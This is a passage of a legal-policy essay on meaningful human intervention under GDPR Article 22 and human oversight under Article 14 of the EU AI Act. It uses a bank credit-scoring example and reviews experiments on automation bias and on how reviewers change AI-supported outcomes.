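A veto window is harder to classify than any of the three. Suppose the bank's system prepares 60 refusals each morning and sends them at 5 p.m. unless an officer stops them. The officer reads 15 files closely, agrees with the system and leaves the other 45 unopened. All 60 letters go out by default, so the officer is a switch for all of them. Baum and Laux say that deliberately letting an output pass makes no causal difference to it, although it certifies the output and a faulty one would have been stopped. Yet a person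 judged 15 of these cases before the refusals took effect, so under premise 1 those 15 are not AI-generated and the other 45 are, which seems right. If so, a corrective human can turn an AI decision into a human one without changing the result or pressing a key.

Such a bank would struggle to prove which refusals were which, since its records would look the same for all 60.

### What ordinary interpretation favours

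Courts usually read a statute by its wording, context and purpose, and they try to give every term some effect. Kaczmarczyk applies the first three methods to Article 22. They can also help to choose between the four readings when applied to both Article 22 and an imaginary statute that says, "An agency may rely on an AI-generated decision if there is meaningful human intervention."

On wording alone, the imaginary statute slightly favours adoption. People still call a picture AI-generated when an editor has chosen it from 20, so the ordinary phrase doesn't imply that no person exercised judgment. "If there is" doesn't specify when the intervention must happen, so sequence is also possible. The wording of Article 22 favours sequence, because "solely" excludes decisions that a person helped to make, and the right to contest "the decision" implies that it has already been made.

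The context supports the same reading. The right to human intervention in Article 22(3) covers only solely automated decisions. If obtaining the intervention meant that the decision had never been solely automated, people would lose the right by using it. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, a sister law of 2016, even combines the two ideas in one sentence, so its drafters evidently saw no contradiction between them. Article 11 prohibits certain decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law authorises them and provides "at least the right to obtain human intervention".

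Context is a less reliable guide to what a term means across different laws. Schwemer and Koivisto show that EU technology law uses "oversight", "intervention" and "review" for different tasks at different moments, and they suggest that legislators consider shared definitions. Until those exist, a court should hesitate to apply the GDPR's meaning of "human intervention" to a statute on another subject.

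Purpose gives no single answer, because legislators have many purposes. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play:

- correcting errors, bias or a poor fit with unusual circumstances
- keeping the system safe when it fails
- giving reasons for the decision
- respecting the dignity of the person affected
- bearing responsibility
- standing in as proof that somebody has done something about automation
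- slowing the process down
- preserving jobs
- linking the system to its users

Some of these roles need a person who looks at the individual. In one of their examples, a medical system calculates the risk of a treatment assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion, but the doctor knows the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. Adoption suits that case best, because a review after the treatment would be too late. The level reading is better suited to catching bias, which is often invisible in a single file and shows up only across thousands. Attribution is better suited to making someone responsible. If the aim is to slow things down, the human has to act before the decision takes effect. If the aim is only to preserve jobs, or to show that somebody has done something, even the officer in version B is enough.

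The argument from dignity has two forms. On what Crootof and colleagues call the strong form, human involvement in itself makes a decision more humane. Letting AI decide and offering human review on request then does badly, since most people never ask for a review and so never deal with a human. On the weaker form, a human matters because the person affected can explain her circumstances and contest the result, and a proper review after the decision can give her that. The weaker form fits Article 22(3) better. Lazcoz and de Hert argue from the article's structure and aims that it requires human intervention as a minimum condition for contesting the decision, which again means that the human reviews a decision the AI has already made.

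The rule that every term in a statute should have some effect counts against the exclusion argument. A court will call a statute contradictory only as a last resort. If the court instead reads the statute as being about human decisions, the word "AI-generated" has almost no effect. The attribution reading has a similar problem, because an organisation's decision is its own whether or not AI or a human is involved. The level reading leaves "solely" with nothing to exclude, unless the court adds conditions that the statute doesn't contain. The sequence reading gives both terms full effect, because the system really decides and the person really intervenes.

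A court should therefore read the imaginary statute as permitting an AI decision with meaningful review afterwards, unless something else in the law shows that the person must act first. The main danger in that reading is that the review becomes a formality. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the UK's new rules, which rely on the same sequence, have already drawn criticism for being ambiguous and encouraging tokenistic human involvement.

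If the statute requires a person to act before the decision takes effect, the AI cannot decide first and leave human intervention for later. In that case, the argument that AI decisions and meaningful human intervention exclude each other is correct. The agency must have a person judge each case, so it makes human decisions with AI support, and "AI-generated" can describe only what that person receives from the system. A drafter who wants this result could prevent the dispute by writing "output" instead of "decision" and stating when the person has to act.

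## What human oversight under Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which means that people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop a system while it is in use. The article is the closest EU law comes to the imaginary statute, but it doesn't mention AI-generated decisions or meaningful human intervention.

Providers and deployers do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for sensitive uses such as credit scoring and hiring were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*), but the July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Courts have therefore had no occasion to apply the article, so the debate about its meaning rests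 on its wording and on commentary.

### The five paragraphs

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can effectively oversee them in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). A bank's scoring tool that showed only "accept" or "refuse" would probably fail this test, however attentive the staff were. The Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło writes in *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle) that a second AI model may help the human overseer but cannot replace one.

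Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is thus one layer of protection among several. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several disciplines, treats it the same way and accepts that oversight cannot address every risk. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, report that the expert group advising the Commission before the Act even thought intensive testing could make up for weaker human supervision.

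Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build measures into the system, such as a screen showing which debts lowered an applicant's score, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second officer check refusals of self-employed applicants. The provider may use either type or both, so it could leave much of the oversight to the bank's staff.

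Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor the system.** An overseer at the bank should be able to notice that refusals doubled after a software update, and find out why.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** This matters most when the system gives information or recommendations to people who then decide.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** Someone who takes a score of 38 for a 38% chance of repayment can't oversee the tool.
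- **Set the output aside.** In any particular situation, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse what it produces.
- **Intervene or stop.** A "stop" button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For a lender, that might mean that applications wait for staff instead of all being refused.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the duty concerning automation bias is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a sentence in the manual would satisfy. In their view, the measures have to reduce the bias, because paragraph 1 demands *effective* oversight. But the provider controls only some of the causes. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the bank sets the workload,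 the training and the targets. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider anxious to comply might make staff so wary of the system that they override correct scores.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces on station cameras with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, justifies this by the serious consequences of a wrong match. One of these people may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log each verification automatically. This is a weakness, because the log can record a verification even when the person barely looked at the face.

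The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Yet a wrong match in these areas can lead to detention or deportation. According to Griesel and Matschak, the Commission wrote in 2021 that AI should never act as a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum. Even where the exception applies, Article 26 prohibits the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, such as from recorded footage.

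### What the deployer has to do

*Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A bank that assigned oversight to a trainee who had no authority to change a refusal would breach this duty, even if its scoring tool had an excellent override function.

The article specifies whom a deployer must assign to oversight without explicitly requiring the deployer to oversee the system. Wojdyło calls this an essential defect but has good reasons for rejecting the reading it permits, in which oversight is optional except for remote biometric identification. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and describe how they implement oversight. If oversight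 were optional, a bank could avoid the rule on competent overseers by not appointing any.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how the system operates. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil this duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, but that compliance doesn't fulfil their duty to assign competent overseers.

The July 2026 amendment relaxed the separate, general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, providers and deployers need only take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. A bank might therefore train its marketing department less strictly, but the people who oversee its scoring tool still need the training that Article 26 requires.

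Under Recital 61 of the Act, AI tools may support judges, but the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity. A recital guides interpretation but does not create a duty by itself, and Article 14 contains no equivalent sentence. Still, a ministry would have trouble reconciling the recital with a system in which software decides small claims and a judge can override it.

### Does a person have to decide each case?

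Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but for most systems it does not require that person to approve each output.

The contrast between paragraphs 4 and 5 is the best evidence that Article 14 does not generally require a human check in every case. Under paragraph 4, the overseer is "enabled" to disregard or reverse an output. Under paragraph 5, which covers only one kind of system, the deployer may not act until people have confirmed the match. Wojdyło also concludes that the Act imposes no general duty to keep a person in each decision. Bauer writes that the article does not require a human to be present, only able to override. That goes slightly too far, because the deployer must assign an overseer, and that person cannot oversee the system if nobody can reach them.

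The opposing case also starts from the wording. The overseer must be able to set the system aside "in any particular situation", which nobody can do in a situation they know nothing about. Wojdyło accepts this argument for irreversible outputs. In his example, an AI system monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes those it flags for cheating. A removed student has lost the exam, so a person must learn of each planned removal beforehand and have time to prevent it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly says that AI agents taking irreversible actions need safeguards such as confirmation prompts. To limit delays, it suggests that the agent continue with any steps that don't depend on the action awaiting approval.

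Spain's AI supervisory agency goes further in a non-binding guideline on Article 14 dated 10 December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). It says that high-risk uses usually need a person to validate each action, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend letting the system act first and having a person review the result, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. In one of its examples, a system proposes how much aid to give families, and the official responsible examines each application and sets the final amount.

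AESIA's advice is sensible for family aid, where a wrong refusal can leave a household without money for food and an extra day's delay probably does less harm. But it is advice about good practice: the guideline does not derive a universal duty from Article 14, and words such as "usually" leave room for exceptions.

A bank can always reverse a loan refusal, but it may not be able to undo the consequences. For example, the applicant may already have lost the car she wanted the money for. A bank that offers urgent loans therefore has a stronger reason to have a person review refusals before they are issued than a bank whose loans are for things that can wait, such as a new kitchen.

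### Can an AI-generated decision comply?

An AI-generated decision can therefore comply with Article 14, provided the system allows effective oversight. The rest of the Act is also written on the assumption that AI systems make some decisions. It lists decisions among a system's possible outputs, and it requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them. The deployer should therefore tell the applicant about the scoring tool in versions A, B and C.

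Version A needs more than a reviewer who waits for complaints. Wojdyło thinks reviewing challenged cases can be enough when an output is reversible, and also recommends regularly testing a sample of results, whether or not anyone challenged them. Sampling seems almost essential for a lender, which would otherwise see only the cases of people who complain. Version A could comply if a competent overseer samples refusals, watches for sudden changes and can stop the tool.

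The Act limits how far some decisions can be left to AI. Two people must normally check a remote biometric identification. The Act also bans certain systems that use profiling to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but not those that support a human assessment, so in practice a person must take part in that assessment. Recital 61 also weighs against automating court judgments.

A broader objection is that watching refusal rates may serve only some of the purposes of oversight. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, finds three claims in the literature about human oversight, namely that it corrects errors and bias, gives somebody responsibility, and brings empathy and attention to individual circumstances. An overseer who watches refusal rates may correct errors and bias, and perhaps take responsibility, but empathy and individual attention need a person who knows,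 for example, that an applicant missed two payments because of a disputed phone bill. *Better together* concludes that the Act only partially puts these aims into practice. That is a fair criticism of the Act, but it does not show that version A would breach it.

### Monitoring and sign-off

Version A may come closer than version B to what Article 14 requires, even though a human acts before every refusal in version B and before none in version A. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. The officer in version B is necessary to the process but does not monitor it. Baum and Laux argue that well-organised oversight under Article 14 may therefore protect people better than the formal human involvement that the wording of Article 22 seems to demand.

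Suppose a data supplier's error makes the tool count every student loan twice. An analyst who watches refusals by age group could spot the jump, stop the tool and have the bank reverse 90 refusals that afternoon. Ten officers each clicking through a share of the files might never notice it.

The reply is that a power to override is worth little if nobody examines individual cases. The disputed phone bill affects only one person, so it doesn't change the analyst's charts or give the analyst a reason to open her file. Monitoring also needs a benchmark, which may be unreliable. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The overseer sees that the tool selected 30% of the women and 40% of the men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. But there were only ten candidates of each sex, and selecting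 four women instead of three would have made the rates equal. The overseer still has to judge whether the process was unfair, and EU discrimination law does not make the provider's threshold binding.

Each argument is right about a different kind of mistake. Baum and Laux show only that good monitoring beats rubber-stamping, not that it beats version C, where an officer reads the file. Their contrast with Article 22 also depends on the article's wording alone, because regulators already refuse to count a token human under it. In a podcast summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), Melanie Fink, who wrote a commentary on Article 14, suggests that people are not good at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but can give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. A bank that followed this suggestion would use analysts and tests to find the tool's errors and have its officers talk to applicants.

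A small bank might ask the officer who approves each refusal to oversee the scoring tool as well. Baum and Laux accept that one person may do both jobs, but warn that someone who keeps a process running loses some of the detachment needed to judge it. They suggest that someone elsewhere in the organisation review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the software flag cases where the officer's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

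### Article 14 and Article 22 of the GDPR

A system can comply with Article 14 and still make decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank might argue that its decisions are not solely automated because a qualified person controls the system. Article 14 requires the overseer to have competence and authority, which data protection authorities also expect of a reviewer.

Article 14 concerns what people are able to do with a system, while Article 22 depends on what someone did in a particular case. The provider must satisfy Article 14 before it sells the tool, and the same compliant tool can then produce a solely automated refusal in version A and support a human decision in version C. Under Article 26, the duties on instructions and oversight don't affect the deployer's other obligations under EU law, which for the bank include the GDPR.

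An overseer can still change one applicant's position. If the overseer really weighs the applicant's file before the refusal takes effect, the decision about her is no longer solely automated, as with the files that an officer reads during a veto window. Baum and Laux make the related point that an overseer who intervenes becomes a necessary cause of that outcome, but not of the outcomes left alone.

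The overseer may also serve as the reviewer whom the applicant can demand under Article 22(3). The override function makes this practical, since a reviewer must be able to reverse the score's effect. But Article 14 does not give the applicant a right to that review. It protects her indirectly, through duties on the provider. Her own rights come from elsewhere, including the GDPR and the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act.

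Nor does a human decision take the tool outside Article 14, because the tool stays high-risk even when an officer decides.

### Building and staffing a credit-scoring system

The four readings of how AI decisions and human intervention fit together require very different amounts of staff time. Suppose the tool puts 300 applicants a day below the cut-off, and a proper review takes 12 minutes. If a person must adopt every refusal, the bank needs 60 hours of review a day, or six hours from each of ten officers. If a person reviews refusals only on request, and one applicant in ten asks, one officer can do the work in six hours.

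| Reading | What the provider builds | Whom the bank staffs | Would this satisfy Article 14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | A hold on each refusal until an officer releases it, and a screen that shows the file before the score | About ten loan officers | Yes, if they examine the files and someone can also monitor and stop the tool. It is more than the article generally requires. |
| Sequence | A way to reopen and reverse a refusal, with a record of the data behind it | One reviewer, and an overseer who monitors the tool and samples refusals | Probably, where the bank can still undo the harm |
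| Level | Refusal and error rates by group, and a cut-off that the bank can change | An analyst and a credit committee | Not alone, because someone must also be able to override a particular refusal |
| Attribution | Nothing beyond the abilities in paragraph 4 | Any competent people with authority and support | The reading does not settle it, since the refusal is the bank's whatever the staff do |

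Supervising an AI system only as a whole does not satisfy Article 14, because the overseer must be able to override or reverse the system's output "in any particular situation". A bank committee that can only move the cut-off cannot reverse the refusal of one applicant. Wojdyło thinks that general supervision might still satisfy the duty to provide a stop button, since the bank could halt a faulty tool and correct it for the future.

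According to AESIA, the deployer chooses how much autonomy to give the system and the provider builds the mechanisms for that choice. A provider that sells to many banks would do well to build both the hold and the reversal function. Adding a hold to the software is cheap compared with paying ten officers to use it, so the dispute is likely to be about the bank's staffing. AESIA also wants the system to record what it proposed and what the person did. That record would help the bank show which refusals an officer changed, but not how carefully the officer read the rest.

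### Guidance and standards

AESIA's most practical suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether staff notice. The aid system, for example, might propose an amount that does not fit a family's income. This resembles the Dutch regulator's mystery shopping, but AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a planted error in live work could cause a real mistake. However, staff who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they do in normal work.

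The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 explain which systems are high-risk but not how to oversee them. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that further guidelines would help with the duties that apply to these systems. The Commission has also sought comments on a template for the fundamental rights assessment that certain deployers must carry out (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The template could matter for oversight because those deployers must describe their oversight measures in the assessment.

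Most of the technical detail should come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard could therefore in effect decide whether an on-screen warning is enough or whether a provider must show that people notice errors. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and AESIA listed it as still under development in December 2025. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how AI standards are being developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

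*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the bank trained its overseer and that the stop button exists, so version B would easily pass. Experiments would be more informative, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that re-enacting an oversight process after something has gone wrong is probably too slow and expensive, and that one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, including the time stamps on decisions. They also want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that a provider could not meet its duty with a warning that research had shown to be useless.

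## Whether human reviewers change AI outcomes in practice

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people who can override a high-risk system, and data protection regulators treat a decision as human if someone properly examined the file. Both approaches assume that the reviewer will catch at least some of the system's mistakes. Legal scholars doubted this before the Act existed. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, argued that the EU's policy papers on AI overlooked earlier research on the weaknesses of human control, and Ben Green (2022) also criticised human oversight. Levitina (2024), in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, cites both and adds that reviewers have biases too, so oversight could make outcomes worse for the people affected. Levitina wants organisations to keep testing how well their reviewers work.

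Several experiments have since given professionals AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The results vary a good deal from one task to another.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine suits these experiments because researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Expertise therefore reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A real product would probably be wrong less often than in 12 cases out of 40,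 so these figures don't predict what happens in a clinic.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors whose suggestions had no planted errors.

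Both groups had AI help, so the trial did not test whether flawed advice is worse than none. The doctors given flawed advice resisted some of it. If they did as well as the other group on their three cases without flawed advice, they still got about 62% of the cases with it right. An older simulated study of 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises, did compare advice with no advice. Correct advice helped participants a great deal, but wrong advice left them less accurate than they were without any.

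A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement does not always show automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure this. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of the consultations where they saw the suggestions, compared with 62.3% of those where they did not.

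When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong answer in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The sample was small, so the difference may be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened anyway. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

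### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to the bank's situation, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers against the clock, which represented work, and decided how much of a sum to return to a lender, which represented repaying a loan.

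In one experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. About a third of them decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

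The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

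The advice still influenced the professionals. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The warning about discrimination did not prevent this. So a bank's officers might often override the score and still pass on its bias.

Choosing strangers for an arithmetic test is very different from hiring. Participants in follow-up sessions also criticised the choice of characteristics and the format of the AI's recommendations. They said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. This may matter more in a real bank than in an experiment, because a real employer can reward or punish its staff.

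*BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study in which people with recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, people chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. The Joint Research Centre's professionals may have resisted AI advice more because they were given a separate grade for each of six characteristics, which gave them more to dispute than a plain recommendation would.

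Field data from Denmark are more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 searches for job candidates made between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters first saw a list of candidates recommended by AI. They could assess the list and then search the CV database themselves, or skip the list and search straight away. The database hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

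Kaya and Bogers judged fairness by whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of selection. The AI's list alone was less fair than the recruiters' own searches, and the fairest results came from recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then searched for more people. A recruiter who only accepts or rejects a shortlist of 20 from 400 applicants doesn't do that extra search, so they can't correct how the AI ranked the other 380.

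The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job looked, so some of the difference may be due to differences between the jobs. The data also end when the recruiter contacts a candidate, so they do not show who was hired.

### A field trial in child protection

The best evidence that professionals can use a score without simply deferring to it comes from a US child protection agency. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial there with 4,681 observations. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The teams looked at the score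 in at least 73% of those decisions.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the score. The teams shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, without investigating more families overall or simply picking those with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that, because the score summarised a family's past records, they had more time to consider what had changed in the family and what the caller was now alleging.

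This case is like version C of the loan example, except that a team takes the place of the loan officer. The workers knew things the algorithm did not, understood roughly what went into the score, and had to discuss each case with colleagues. A loan officer who works alone and sees only the information the scoring system uses has none of these advantages.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers who saw the algorithm's score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain because law and practice ruled out a comparison group in which the algorithm made the decisions, so they had to calculate what would have happened.

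### How review can add errors

A reviewer can change outcomes and still make them less accurate. Suppose the bank's system refuses 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 50 of them. Officers review every refusal. They correct 30% of the errors, which is 15, but they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 950 correct refusals, which is 19. The number of errors rises from 50 to 54:

50 − (0.30 × 50) + (0.02 × 950) = 54

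These officers have intervened in 34 cases and may have read every file carefully. Their review could easily count as meaningful human intervention under the regulators' criteria, even though the share of correct decisions has fallen from 95% to 94.6%.

Correct decisions far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides can add more errors than review removes. The same officers would improve the results of a less accurate system. If the system had been wrong about 200 of the 1,000 applicants, they would have corrected 60 errors and added 16, leaving 156. At these rates, review improves accuracy only if the system is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. A bank that buys a better scoring tool and keeps its old review process may therefore find that review now makes its decisions less accurate.

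The 30% is invented, but it is close to a measured rate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Officers who reversed refusals at those rates would correct 22 of the 50 errors but create 95 new ones, leaving 123 errors in total. That total is probably too high for a bank, because people who doubt an output often leave it unchanged.

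The total also gives every error equal weight. Because the officers review only refusals, the 15 corrections are loans to people who should have been approved, and the 19 new errors are loans to people who may struggle to repay. Someone who thinks it much worse to refuse a good borrower than to accept a bad one could reasonably prefer the 54 errors to the original 50.

### What an override rate hides

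The officers in this example have an override rate of 3.4%, which doesn't show that more than half of their overrides were mistakes. A low rate is just as hard to interpret unless we know how often the system is wrong, so the Spanish police's 95% agreement with VioGén proves very little.

People can also improve results a lot while rarely rejecting what AI proposes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions in teams with two AI systems. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from what both systems had suggested. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with just over a third for the people alone and about three quarters for the better of their two AI systems on each question. The people contributed mostly by choosing well when the systems disagreed. A bank officer who sees a single score has no such choice to make, so the result does not show that low override rates in banks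 are harmless.

To tell good review from passive review, a bank would need to know how many errors its officers catch and how many correct refusals they overturn. Planting errors could help it measure the first, and it could measure the second by tracking how officers handle ordinary, correct refusals. Another possible check, suggested by the Spanish doctors' trial, is to have some officers decide without seeing the score and count how often they reach the same wrong answer.

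Each of these methods needs a right answer to compare with. In lending, the right answer is often unknown because applicants the bank refuses never get the chance to repay. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue that a court can hardly find that automation bias affected a reviewer's decision if nobody can say what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and that ideas of a fair outcome can change over time.

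### Better screens, training and selective review

Training alone did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether showing doctors information about ChatGPT's accuracy would help. Seventy-two doctors with AI training each assessed six cases with ChatGPT's suggestions, and the suggestions for three cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its accuracy for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

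The rating came from three other language models, so these doctors were partly deciding which AI to believe. Such a rating may be a good way to catch mistakes, but it is less clear that it makes the doctors' judgment independent of AI, particularly if all the models tend to get the same cases wrong.

Other tools help a reviewer find the evidence. A US default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim, and a reviewer must check that the claimant's papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant that supplied citations raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points over 204 paired comparisons and saved time. A loan officer might benefit from similar help, such as a link from each debt that lowered the score to the document that records it.

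Reviewers also need a manageable task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted to know exactly what their job was and to exchange views with other reviewers. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also complained that nobody told them when to override the AI or whether their decisions had turned out well. The Centre's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers such guidance, along with data on their own performance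 and possible biases.

Selective review follows the same logic by sending people only the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the bank can flag 100 of its 1,000 refusals, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. At the same rates as before, the officers would correct 12 errors and add about one. That would leave 39 errors, compared with 54 when they review all 1,000 refusals.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a version of this for US food benefits. A caseworker decides first, a language model flags likely mistakes, and a person reviews the flagged cases before payment. The simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see. That is a far higher share than the doctors or the education experts caught, although reviewers who know which files are suspect should do better than those who have to search them all. Flagging may also make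 reviewers too ready to find something wrong.

Any method of flagging will miss some errors. In the example, ten wrong refusals are in the 900 files that nobody reads. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) therefore has experts grade some AI answers by the standards they apply to their own work before an organisation decides which answers to release without review. Selective review also has a legal drawback, because the 900 unread refusals are decisions made by AI and fall under Article 22.

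### When the system is the better judge

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. They measured differences in standard deviations to put different tasks on one scale. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights the result that matters most for review, which is that the combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

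*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work with many more experiments, including some on generative AI. The gain over people alone is now 0.53, and the loss against the better of person or AI alone is 0.35. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the 2024 figure is within the margin of error. Results varied greatly between tasks, so the averages don't predict the result at a particular bank.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in a 2024 trial of 50 US doctors, those with a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who used it gained little of its advantage.

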